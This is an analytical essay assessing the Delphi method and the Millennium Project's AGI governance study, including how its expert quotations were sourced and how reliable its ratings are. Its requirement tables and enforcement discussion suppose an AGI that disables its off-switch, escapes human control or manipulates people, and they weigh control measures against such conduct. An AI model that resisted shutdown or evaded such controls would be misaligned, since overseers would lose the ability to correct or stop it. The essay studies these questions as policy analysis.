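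Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Some studies compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", in which a researcher combines people's separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve of these studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so the benefit may come from having any sensible structure.

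A count like this does not show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory Delphis differ greatly from the original idea, for example in the panelists' expertise and the feedback they receive. They thought a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better, which is plausible but unproven. Gordon claims less for the method than the experiments would allow. He thinks it is probably "no more accurate" than any other source of expert judgment, whether one person or a group, and values it for collecting and organising judgments.

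### Does it matter whether there are rounds?

Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011) made the first serious comparison of real-time and conventional Delphi surveys in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, and found no significant differences in the results. However, Quirke and colleagues point out that the surveys had different participants and data. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the two procedures are equivalent.

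In a randomised trial, Quirke and colleagues assigned 222 parents, clinicians and researchers to either a real-time Delphi or one with three rounds. They wanted to know which outcomes studies of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function in newborn babies, should always measure. Both groups rated the importance of the same outcomes from 1 to 9.

The real-time version was open for 14 weeks, compared with 20 for the version with rounds, and 83% of its participants finished, compared with 54%. The higher completion rate is a substantial advantage because, if the people who leave are busier or more annoyed by finding themselves in the minority, the final round of a classic Delphi can show growing agreement even though nobody has changed their mind.

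The two groups gave a different priority to 26 of the 92 outcomes, or 28%. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the absence of rounds, because two panels that used the same procedure would also have disagreed about some outcomes, and the trial had no second panel of either kind to measure this. The trial also could not show which version was more accurate, because there is no correct list of important outcomes.

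The order in which people joined did have an effect. Most participants in the real-time group kept their first ratings, but among those who changed them, people who joined later tended to end up closer to the group's average than people who joined early. This looks like anchoring, in which a number people have already seen influences their judgment. To avoid an unrepresentative start, the researchers had 17 people from all the stakeholder groups give their ratings before the survey opened to everyone else. Participants also rated each item before they saw the charts. Without these precautions, the first few answers could have more influence.

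The completion rate can also make a real-time Delphi look more thorough than it was. Everyone who finishes a classic Delphi has looked at the questions several times, but in a real-time Delphi, someone who answers once and never returns can count as complete. In the results, that person looks the same as someone who came back, read all the arguments and saw no reason to change. If most people visit once, the exercise is close to an ordinary online survey that shows its interim results. A report on a real-time Delphi should therefore give the number of people who came back and the number of answers they changed.

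### Forecasts, ideas and support for policies

Gordon distinguishes questions about what will happen, what ought to happen, and how to bring it about. Each kind needs a different test, and Gordon notes that each may also need different experts.

Agreement within a panel is a poor measure of a forecast's accuracy, as the 1964 study illustrates. Its automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. In the third questionnaire, the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. Gordon and Helmer then clarified that "understand" meant being able to respond to printed questions in English. In the final questionnaire, the median was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. No machine could do this in 2000, and none came close until the language models of the 2020s. The third-round forecast, with its later median and upper quartile, was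 therefore more accurate than the final one, on which the panel agreed more closely.

Organisers can't yet check a forecast for 2050, but they can include questions that will resolve within a year or two and score the panel on those, as forecasting tournaments do. They can also keep each participant's first answer and check later whether the revised answers were more accurate.

A hand-picked panel is not a serious problem if the aim is to collect ideas, and even Sackman allowed that a Delphi might be useful for exploring a problem informally. An unusual proposal from one participant may be more useful than the group's average rating of it. A panel whose members all know the same things is a greater concern. Gordon warns that asking experts to recommend other experts tends to find cliques, and suggests listing the skills a study needs in a table and checking that the panel covers each one.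 One could also show the finished list of ideas to people from a different field and see how much they add.

Measuring support for a policy is the hardest of the three uses, and it matters most for a survey about how to govern AGI. The Project's panels are not random samples, and Gordon says that one panel's results do not predict the answers of a larger population, or even of another Delphi panel. He expects between 35% and 75% of invitees to accept, and those who accept have selected themselves. An expert who thinks that AGI is distant, or that treaties on it are hopeless, has less reason than most to fill in a long questionnaire about governing it.

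Feedback adds to the problem, because participants can see which proposals are popular before they settle on their final ratings. The result also can't be checked against any fact. Dalkey suggested a more modest test for value judgments, checking whether two similar groups independently reach similar answers. An organiser could do this with little extra work by randomly splitting the invited experts into two panels that can't see each other's results.

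The people who run the survey can also influence it. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, reviewed 15 medical studies and found that methods and reporting varied widely. They recommended that researchers describe their decisions clearly, keep dropout low and avoid imposing their own views on participants. Avoiding such influence is particularly difficult for the Project, which campaigns for some of the proposals its panels rate.

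## What did the 55 experts of Phase 1 say, and how were their views collected?

In the first phase of its AGI study, the Millennium Project wrote 22 open questions and sorted people's statements under them by name. The statements came from 55 people whom the Project calls AGI experts and thought leaders, and they make up almost all of *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, published in August 2023. The phase had no ratings and no second round, so it was not a Delphi.

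Questions 1 to 3 cover how AGI might arise and what could go wrong. Questions 4 to 6 cover values and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. Questions 7 to 14 cover governance, and the rest cover control, including enforcement, organised crime and quantum computing. Question 9 is about the harm that regulation could do, but the list, like Glenn's 2021 draft, includes no question about whether AGI needs international governance at all.

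The Millennium Project started before AGI existed because it thought that agreeing on a treaty, designing a governance system and beginning to run it would probably take ten years, and some developers thought AGI was possible in that time (*Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance*, 2023).

### Interviews and borrowed words

The Millennium Project says it interviewed some of the 55 experts, received written answers from others and took the views of the rest from their online statements. People answered only the questions they chose. *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting* (2023), a set of slides by The Millennium Project, reports that the team interviewed about 25 people and "documented another 30". Glenn had planned 25 interviews in 2021, so the Project roughly followed its plan, then more than doubled the list with public material.

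Readers mostly can't tell who belongs to which group. The list of names notes sources for only one person, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, whose words came from YouTube and the company's blog. Links and labels in the text show that the words of Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also came from YouTube clips, and that a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, came from Twitter. Bill Gates's only answer has no source.

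Altman's answer to question 1 is taken almost word for word from OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The Project kept the passages on releasing AI gradually and left out the ones that matter most for governance. In those passages, OpenAI wrote that developers might at some point need independent review before they train new systems, that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and that major governments should have insight into the largest training runs. Altman does not appear under any of the governance questions.

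Some statements appear under questions they don't quite fit. For example, Musk's entry under question 16, on organised crime and terrorism, is a general call for a regulator to stop companies from cutting corners.

The Project also printed two answers by ChatGPT, under questions 19 and 21, in the same format as the human answers and without the prompts. Under question 19, ChatGPT suggested an audit system that pauses an AGI when it does something unexpected and works out why it failed or caused harm. The same idea appears, in much the same words, among the requirements for developers in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the Phase 2 report. The idea's origin is unclear, because ChatGPT may have been repeating part of the Project's prompt. But two Finnish futures researchers, Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023), in *International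 Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, included it among what they described as the interviewees' views.

### Who did most of the talking

The number of people who answered each question ranged from 31 for question 1 to four for question 14, which asked where the best work on AGI governance was taking place. Ben Goertzel, who runs the decentralised AI network SingularityNET, replied, "This interview!" He answered 21 of the 22 questions. An anonymous retiree from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, answered 19. David Kelley of the company AGI Lab and Juan Del Ser of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia each answered 17.

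These four people supplied about 30% of all the answers, and more than 40% of those from question 9 onwards. Three of them have unusually strong opinions. Kelley wants no regulation of AI, Goertzel thinks most regulation does harm, and the retired OECD contributor would give a global authority almost unlimited power to prevent superintelligence. The later answers may therefore make opinion look more polarised than it was among all 55 experts.

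Several contributors also had ties to the study. Goertzel was on the steering committee that Glenn proposed in 2021, and an editor from SingularityNET served on the Project's AGI team. Paul Werbos, one of the 55, was also on that team. Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark came from the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for Phase 1.

The Project describes the 55 experts as coming from the United States, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia, although two of them worked in Israel. Six are anonymous, including both Russians and three of the six people from China. When Heinonen and Pättikangas presented the study to a Finnish discussion group, participants noted that the experts were overwhelmingly male and mostly American or Chinese. They wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would have brought different views.

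### How might AGI arise?

Contributors disagreed about whether existing methods were enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that next-token prediction, in which a language model learns to guess the next piece of a text, could surpass human intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted developers to abandon such generative models for systems that learn how the world works by observing it. Goertzel proposed joining a language model to a logic engine and a system that learns by evolution. He thought the combination might produce human-level AI in a few years.

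Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that language models seemed to lack any coherent internal model of the world, and he expected that developing the missing ideas would take at least a decade. Lambert Hogenhout, who led data analytics at the UN Secretariat, doubted that AGI would arrive at a clear moment, because people redefine it whenever the tools improve.

The retired OECD contributor explained why this dispute matters to regulators. If AGI requires a large increase in computing power, governments need to supervise only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers. If better algorithms or clever combinations of existing models are enough, far more groups could build it, and all of them would need supervision.

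Tallinn's main proposal, which depends on the same point, was to limit the number of operations that a developer may use to train a "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody understands. He saw a trade-off between sophisticated criteria for what developers shouldn't do and a rule that is easy to enforce, and an auditor can measure the number of operations. But such a limit catches only systems that need a lot of training computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering it as methods improve.

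Tallinn also supported the open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he discussed it with London Futurists in *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn*. He valued such a pause partly as an experiment to show whether the laboratories could pause.

### Can rivals cooperate during a race?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was among the more hopeful contributors on questions 7 and 21, which deal with cooperation and arms races. He pointed out that governments negotiated nuclear treaties during the Cold War because each side might have lost more by staying away. He expected China to take part for a similar reason, since authoritarian governments also fear losing control. Russell added that nobody benefits from winning the race unless safety is assured everywhere.

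Irakli Beridze, of the UN's centre on AI and robotics, thought any workable agreement had to begin at the UN and include companies, as the chemical industry took part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. An anonymous contributor from a Chinese technology association favored giving companies the same rights as governments.

Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He proposed in his answer to question 7 that it oversee agreements on developing and using AGI. In his answer to question 21, he gave it the narrower job of regulating the use of AGI in weapons, with authority from the UN General Assembly. He also hoped to reduce secrecy through transparency rules, limits on transfers of technology and data, and joint research between countries.

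Goertzel saw "no possibility" that treaties between governments would really slow AGI down. He expected countries to sign and then break them, because most people want the technology and it makes the countries that develop it richer and more powerful. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Sciences also thought no treaty could stop the race to develop AGI, but blamed human biology.

Goertzel's argument is the better of the two, and it shows what Bengio's comparison leaves out. Giving up some nuclear warheads cost the superpowers very little income, while giving up AGI could cost a country a great deal. The Cold War is a useful precedent only if governments come to believe that AGI threatens them as much as nuclear war did. The retired OECD contributor seems to have understood this, since the first of ten suggested steps was a shared body of evidence about the danger. The contributor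 also thought that domestic laws and agreements between a few countries, starting with the United States and China, might be enough in the short term.

### Which kind of governance, and what harm could it do?

The Project printed its seven candidate models in an appendix, but the contributors mostly made their own suggestions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, also wanted something like the IAEA, and argued that companies would dislike having to satisfy 193 countries. Russell called such a body a start. He thought hardware would eventually have to block any code without a safety certificate. Bengio favoured independent audits, with bans on unacceptably risky systems, as in the pharmaceutical and nuclear industries. Goertzel preferred voluntary agreements among companies, universities and researchers, which can change faster than treaties. He expected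 companies to break these voluntary agreements too.

Hogenhout examined the comparison with the IAEA most carefully. Atomic bombs already existed when governments created the agency, but nobody knew what AI would be able to do in five or ten years. Nuclear programmes need rare materials and special equipment, while AI researchers publish their methods and many people can get the hardware. AI also has no clear boundary like the one between nuclear power and bombs, and its military uses may not be the main risk. Hogenhout still thought an agency could prevent some harm and spread the benefits more fairly.

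Only six people answered question 9, about the harm governance could do. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, gave the EU's data protection law as an example of well-meant rules written by people who don't understand the technology. The Russian Academy contributor suspected that whichever country led the race could quietly design global rules to preserve its lead. Goertzel expected large companies to take control of the regulations and use them to shut out competitors, while intelligence agencies ignored the rules.

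The retired OECD contributor, who wanted the strictest controls of anyone, similarly feared that somebody could seize a powerful global authority and use it for other ends. To guard against this, the contributor proposed under question 13 limiting the authority's mandate to preventing extinction. The contributor also conceded that slower AI development could delay medical advances that would save hundreds of millions of lives, but considered extinction much worse.

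### How much force would a convention need?

The wording of question 15, which seven people answered, changed over time. In the appendix, the Project asks what powers would make "an international AGI treaty" effective. The question printed above the answers is about "a UN Convention on AGI", and in the November 2023 slides it is about "the UN Agency". Each change brought the question closer to what the Project was campaigning for.

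| Contributor | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|
| Beridze | A verification system that all parties trust |
| Yang | Audits and certification, backed by inspections, fines and sanctions |
| Anonymous, Chinese foreign-policy institute | International criminal law and Interpol, with government support |
| Karl Schroeder, science-fiction author | A compulsory chip that adds fixed goals to every AI system |
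| Del Ser | Monitoring, certification and accountable owners in every country of use |
| Anonymous, OECD (retired) | Any power necessary, including invasion and a change of leadership |
| Goertzel | Worldwide "fascist" control, which he opposes |

Goertzel and the retired OECD contributor both think that reliable control of AGI would take more coercive power than any international body has ever had. Goertzel concludes that nobody should try, while the OECD contributor concludes that the world must be ready to use such power because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity. They disagree mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is. The other contributors want powers closer to those of existing regulators, which may be enough to govern cooperative companies but would be unlikely to stop a determined government.

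The retired OECD contributor took the argument furthest under question 22, on issues that the study had missed. If researchers conclude in the coming years that nobody can guarantee a safe superintelligence, the contributor argued, governments might need to stop AI development for perhaps 10 to 20 years. As the means of building a superintelligence spread, a ban on large data centres would no longer be enough, and governments might have to remove smaller computers and eventually destroy almost all computing capacity. Without years of preparation, civilisation would probably collapse, so the contributor wanted people to start planning now for a good life without digital technology.

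This is a conditional argument, and its author admitted elsewhere that a global pause might have very little chance of success. But it does identify a problem with proposals for a pause, which would get harder to maintain every year that it didn't produce a solution. Each step also makes the remedy more dangerous, and if the world gave up its computers, any country that secretly kept some would have an enormous advantage.

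### The timelines three years on

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, thought that general AI would be possible by 2025, the only date in the collection that has already passed. The Millennium Project (2026) still expected AI systems more capable than people to arrive "within the next few years", so by its reckoning he was too early. But he was closer than the missed date suggests. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

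Russell expected the necessary ideas to take at least ten years, and perhaps another ten to work at the scale of AGI. One ability he found missing was planning over long periods at several levels of abstraction. Judging by what agents can do in December 2026, AI improved greatly at this much sooner than he expected, at least in software. But his own example was a robot that must send commands to its motors every millisecond, and success in programming is weaker evidence of progress in robotics.

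Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, predicted in 2023 that there would be no programmers in five years. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but engineers still direct and review the work. He was largely right about the writing of code, but with less than two years left, the job probably won't disappear by his deadline.

The retired OECD contributor's range of one to five years for AGI also extends to 2028. In a more recent post, *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI forecasts that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff by March 2028.

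### What the collection can support

Phase 1 works well as a list of issues. It puts specific proposals next to serious objections, so a reader who favours one scheme will find an expert explaining why it could fail.

The Phase 1 selection of quotations can't show how many experts support a given view. Of the 55 experts, 30 have no answer under any of the questions on cooperation, governance options, enforcement and arms races (questions 7, 8, 15 and 21). They may have disagreed or lacked interest, or the Project may just have found no suitable quotation.

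Two summaries of the same answers emphasized different points. Heinonen and Pättikangas reported that many respondents said nobody should regulate the development of AGI itself. In its press release, The Millennium Project listed as key findings that international cooperation is essential and that enforcement may require extraordinary powers, potentially including military ones. The point about military powers comes mainly from the retired OECD contributor. The release also said that AGI could arrive in the next few years, without mentioning Russell's longer timeline.

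The release even changed a quotation. According to the report, Sutskever thinks that "next token prediction could surpass human intelligence", which is a claim about a training method. The release replaces "next token prediction" with "the next advance", which sounds like a warning that the danger is one advance away.

Later descriptions of the sourcing were less accurate. The 2023 release mentioned both interviews and "collected insights", but in the Phase 2 report The Millennium Project wrote that it had submitted the questions to 55 leading experts. Di Berardo (2025), in *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, a press release on the Project's website, named Musk, Altman and Gates as contributors "who responded to 22 critical questions". The three have six entries in total, under five of the questions, and none under the four on cooperation,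 options, enforcement and arms races. At least some of Altman's and Musk's words come from public statements, and the Project has published no evidence that any of the three saw the questions.

The publisher of Glenn's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the book that Di Berardo was announcing, was more careful and wrote only that it "shares the views" of the 55. A Millennium Project web page with the same title likewise describes the views as "collected". Yet in August 2026 the Project announced another report that draws on "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers", about 30 more than it had counted in 2023.

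## What did the real-time Delphi of 2023 find?

For Phase 2 of its AGI study, the Millennium Project turned the statements from Phase 1 into 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and added five models of global governance. An international panel rated them in a real-time Delphi between 15 November and 31 December 2023. Most panelists gave the highest rating to rules that keep AGI under human control. They were much less sure about institutions, and no majority expected either of the two models built around a UN agency to be highly effective.

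### Who took part

The Project recruited participants through its Nodes and other contacts. Five days after the survey opened, Di Berardo also posted an invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), on the Project's website. She asked for AGI experts, politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists, and told them to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. She told readers that someone had recommended them for their experience, but she also included the access code, so anyone who found the page could take part. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated.

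According to The Millennium Project, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them gave at least one answer. The Project says 113 people looked without answering, although the difference between the first two figures is 109. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. By region, 39% came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. These percentages fit a total of about 306 people, so they probably include many who signed in without answering.

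The Project also published the names of a little over 210 participants. They come from 47 countries, and four of the participants are based in Africa. Many are academics, consultants or professional futurists. Stuart Russell took part, as did at least four others from the 55 of Phase 1, but the list includes nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It includes Glenn, Gordon, Di Berardo and three people who now sit on the Project's board. These six were a small part of the panel, but they could rate proposals their own organisation had written.

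Some later descriptions overstate the size of the panel. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) credits the results to a survey of 335 people, and the organisation's current page about the study says that 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts assessed the proposals. That is nearly 50% more than the 229 people who answered any of the questions. The publisher of the 2025 book in which Glenn reprinted the results advertises the latest thinking of "300 AGI experts", although its figure of 47 countries matches the list of names. The futurist David Wood, who helped write the questions for Phase 1, gave the correct figure of 229 in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, a 2025 post on his blog, dw2.

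The Project also didn't publish how many people rated each requirement, though it should have. It counted 2,109 answers in numbers and text, 920 of them ratings of the five models. If every other rating counted as one answer, an average of no more than 29 people rated each requirement. If a block of seven requirements counted as one answer, the number could be well over a hundred. The second reading is more likely, since 179 to 190 people rated each model. The Project doesn't report how many people returned to the questionnaire or how many ratings they changed, either.

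### Rules for the AGI itself

Participants rated each requirement on a scale up to 10, and the Project published the share who chose 9 or 10. Seventeen of the 41 requirements concern what an AGI may do or how people can stop it. They appear below, shortened and grouped by subject, with the number of the question each came under.

| Subject | Requirement | Question | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
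| Human control | AGI cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 5 | 75% |
| | People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks the rules | 1 | 70% |
| | AGI cannot operate its own power switch or another AGI's | 6 | 66% |
| | Proof that the AGI shuts down automatically if it breaks the rules | 5 | 65% |
| | Built-in software pauses the AGI after an unexpected or undesired action | 3 | 55% |
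| | Criteria for when an AGI may act alone and when it must ask | 5 | 52% |
| | Human supervision of self-improvement and self-replication | 6 | 41% |
| Conduct | AGI identifies itself as AI, never as a person | 3 | 74% |
| | No operation or changes by unauthorised people or machines | 3 | 73% |
| | No subliminal or psychological manipulation of people | 3 | 68% |
| | No changes to historical data or records | 3 | 66% |
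| | Output carries a notice that an AGI generated it | 5 | 60% |
| | AGI respects Asimov's three laws of robotics | 6 | 60% |
| | AGI reinforces human development instead of treating people as commodities | 6 | 51% |
| | AGI distinguishes how people act from how they should act | 6 | 45% |
| | People can find out why an AGI requests an action, and on what assumptions | 3 | 41% |
| | AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 3 | 29% |

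The support for an off-switch is the survey's most convincing result. Four requirements are versions of this idea, and at least 65% of raters gave each one top marks. One participant, however, pointed out that someone could trigger the switch by mistake or as an attack, and suggested shutting down separate modules instead of the whole system. Another worried about the sudden shutdown of an AGI that runs health services.

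The result for Asimov's laws is less reassuring. In his stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. A participant objected that the laws are "a fictional plot device" and that Asimov repeatedly showed them to be inadequate and contradictory. The second law also requires a robot to obey any human being, whereas 73% of raters strongly wanted an AGI to refuse unauthorised people. The 60% who favoured the laws probably approved of the general idea of safe and obedient machines more than of these three rules.

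### Rules for licences and a UN agency

The other 24 requirements concern developers, governments and the proposed agency.

| Subject | Requirement | Question | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and audits | Strict security and vetting of staff | 2 | 59% |
| | Developer proves safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 2 | 57% |
| | Demonstration of how to prevent deepfakes and disinformation | 2 | 52% |
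| | Proof of alignment with international principles and standards | 2 | 50% |
| | Audit of training material for bias and shared human values | 5 | 49% |
| | Unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties | 5 | 47% |
| | National licensing includes continuous audits | 2 | 44% |
| | Clear national liability laws and a defined role for the UN agency | 2 | 40% |
| | National licensing procedures, as a label of trust | 1 | 39% |
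| | Users keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder | 2 | 33% |
| | Software in the AGI for continuous real-time auditing | 1 | 29% |
| International agency | Ability to address and deter AGI arms races | 4 | 66% |
| | Managers include AGI experts and ethicists | 4 | 60% |
| | Watch for early signs of superintelligence | 6 | 59% |
| | Compliance with a potential UN convention on AGI | 1 | 57% |
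| | Agility to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI | 1 | 56% |
| | Clear distinction between governing AGI and governing ANI | 1 | 49% |
| | Ability to govern both centralised and decentralised AGI | 4 | 47% |
| | UN access to AGI code at random times to review ethics | 5 | 40% |
| | Protocols for AGIs from different countries and companies to interact | 4 | 39% |
| | Ability to intercept chips and electricity for serious repeat offenders | 4 | 38% |
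| | An independent monitoring system like the UN's climate panel | 1 | 38% |
| | UN governance software in every AGI, updated like anti-virus software | 4 | 33% |
| | Learn from how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance | 4 | 28% |

Scores in this table were generally lower. The median for both groups was 47%, compared with 65% for the median requirement on human control and 60% for the median requirement on conduct. One participant explained that limits built into an AGI seemed more realistic than the institutional proposals and gave users more immediate assurance.

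The panel also seems to have preferred the aims of international governance to its tools. Deterring arms races and complying with a convention rated well, but inspections, access to code, control of chips and national licences all fell below 50%. Compliance with a treaty means little without some of these measures, and several people doubted that the UN could carry them out. One thought the UN could never control the supply of chips or power without a large expansion of international policing, and another called it practically impossible to audit training data that may run to trillions of tokens.

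The Project published only the share of raters who gave each measure a 9 or 10, so a score of 28% doesn't mean that the other 72% were opposed. Some of them may have given it an 8. One person gave the software idea a 7 because it seemed unrealistic, and gave two other measures an 8 because they doubted that the UN could implement them. The question on additional rules also included an item called "Others", which 31% rated 9 or 10, a larger share than three of the actual proposals received. Some raters may have had a proposal of their own in mind, but the result shows that a gap of a few points means little at the bottom of the list.

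Participants also seem to have used the rating scale differently. The Project's results don't define a 10, which could mean that a measure is important, desirable or workable. One participant gave monitoring for superintelligence a 10 partly to influence the agenda, explaining that "scoring this highly makes it more likely those discussions will happen".

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this confusion in *Governing rapid technological change*, a two-round Delphi study of European AI governance with 29 experts. They had the experts rate the probability and desirability of several policies separately. The policies rated most desirable, such as more citizen participation, tended to be rated less probable. The Project couldn't have detected that kind of gap with its single score. In the methods handbook, Gordon had given a sample question about how "effective and practical"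 a measure is. With that wording, respondents would at least know what to rate, although they would have to combine two judgments in one number.

### The five models

Each participant rated how effective a model would be, from very high to very low. The Project published full counts of these ratings, so readers can check its calculations.

The multi-stakeholder model is a TransInstitution, a body run jointly by governments, companies and other groups, that uses narrow AI systems to carry out particular requirements. The multi-agency model centres on a UN AGI agency and gives some functions to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. In the decentralised model, AGI emerges from the work of many developers and nobody owns it. Another model puts the most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision,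 with equal access for all countries in the treaty. The last is a UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and one for AGI.

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | High or very high | Mean (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 50.3% | 3.43 |
| UN-led multi-agency system | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 46.2% | 3.29 |
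| Decentralised AGI | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 44.9% | 3.26 |
| Supervised computing centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 41.7% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41.1% | 3.16 |

The mean counts very high as 5 and very low as 1. The Project reports 51% for the first model and 47% for the second because it added percentages that it had already rounded. The leading model had a majority of one, with 90 of 179 people rating it high or very high, and this small error makes that majority look slightly clearer.

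The order depends on very few people's answers. If three of those who rated the multi-agency system high had chosen 50/50, it would have come third instead of second. Two such changes for the computing centres would have put them last, where they already are by mean score. Participants could skip questions, so the models didn't all have the same raters, and their totals differ by up to 11 people.

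In a random sample of about 180 people, each of these shares would have a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way. But according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that margin applies only when everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Project did not select its panel this way, so the calculation only gives an idea of how noisy the figures would be if it had. The guide also describes a ranking problem from the 2016 US presidential campaign, when television networks chose debate participants by poll averages that sometimes differed by tenths of a point.

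The computing centres scored 0.36 lower on average than the multi-stakeholder body, a difference that looks larger than chance would usually produce between random samples of this size. The centres scored lower mainly because more people thought they would fail. About 36% rated the centres low or very low, against 20% for the multi-stakeholder body. Critics mentioned the centres' appeal to hackers, the loss of commercial profit and the difficulty of deciding which chips count as the most powerful. One argued that anyone with a good gaming computer could already develop AI systems.

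The panel didn't reach a consensus on any model. Ojanen and colleagues required more than 60% of answers to fall in the top two or bottom two of five categories for even a low level of consensus, and none of the Project's models came near that. More people supported than opposed the two UN models, by 85 to 45 for the multi-agency system and 78 to 49 for the two divisions, but in each case more than half the raters were undecided or pessimistic.

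The wording of the models adds to the uncertainty. One model combined a multi-stakeholder body with enforcement by narrow AI, so someone who liked the first but distrusted the second had to give both a single rating. The decentralised model describes how AGI might arise more than how anyone would govern it, and some comments read as forecasts. Two participants wrote that it would probably or certainly happen anyway. Participants also did not have to choose among the models, so they could think all five would work, or think one would work and still not want it.

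### What the questionnaire took for granted

The first question was what design concepts to include "for a UN AGI Agency to certify national licensing". Questions 2, 4 and 5 also assumed such an agency. These four questions contained 28 of the 41 requirements, including the highest-rated and the lowest-rated. A person who wanted an off-switch but no UN agency could not express this in the rating.

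This matters most for the convention. The 57% who gave it a 9 or 10 were rating one feature of a hypothetical UN agency. They may have wanted a convention, or they may have thought only that a UN agency, if created, should have a treaty to enforce. The figure therefore doesn't show that 57% of experts favour a UN convention on AGI.

None of the questions offered the option of creating no new body, so participants couldn't compare the five models with an alternative such as national laws coordinated by existing organisations. They could suggest alternatives only in the comments. One participant proposed subsidiarity, under which the UN would act only where citizens and states couldn't regulate themselves. Another preferred private competition and asked, "who regulates the regulators?" A third thought that no global model could work until AGI was mature and its dangers were well understood.

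The Project also did not ask the panel to rate two models from its *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), a set of slides from November. The slides' first example was an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization. Several experts in Phase 1 had proposed something similar, but Glenn's team thought such an agency would probably be too static for AGI. The other model was an online system that would govern through information alone. A rating of the IAEA model would have been especially useful.

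All six questions about requirements were limited to non-military AGI, yet the fourth included the ability to deter arms races. One participant pointed out the contradiction, and another expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research.

Some results also suggest that small changes in wording mattered a lot. A rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI and never as a person got 74%, while a rule that it must label its output got 60%. Continuous audits got 44% as part of national licensing but 29% as software that connects every AGI to governance systems. The items in each pair do differ in substance, but the gaps of 14 and 15 points are larger than the gap between the first and last of the five models.

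### From ratings to recommendations

In the executive summary, The Millennium Project rearranged the requirements into recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users, but left out the ratings. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell that the first recommendation for the UN, to learn from the verification of weapons treaties, received the fewest top marks from the panel of all 41 requirements (28%). It may still be good advice, since a new agency could learn something from earlier inspectors.

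The summary also omits the most popular requirement, that an AGI must be unable to disable a human-controlled off-switch. The closest recommendation concerns an AGI's control over its own power switch, but a system that can't switch itself off might still be able to stop someone else from doing so. The summary also leaves out the requirement, which got 70%, that people and automatic systems be able to turn off an AGI that breaks the rules. Yet user logs and control over the chip sales of repeat offenders, which got 33% and 38%, each appear twice.

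Some general statements in the summary have no ratings to support them. The Project writes that most of the panel agreed that governance must be both global and national, with many kinds of stakeholders involved throughout, and that most recognised a common existential threat from unregulated AGI. None of the 12 questions covered either point. The team may have drawn these conclusions from the comments, but it had shortened the comments and didn't count how many people held each view.

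The Millennium Project later used the results for advocacy. Its *Briefing Sheet on Governaning AGI* (2024) calls for legal text to authorise a national licensing system and recommends Phase 2 in particular for thinking through the issues. That is a reasonable use of the material, although only 39% of raters had given national licensing procedures a 9 or 10. By August 2026, the Project was advertising the report as containing the regulations and governance "that will be necessary". The survey can't show that they are necessary, since participants were rating a list of suggestions.

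### Did the exercise improve the ideas?

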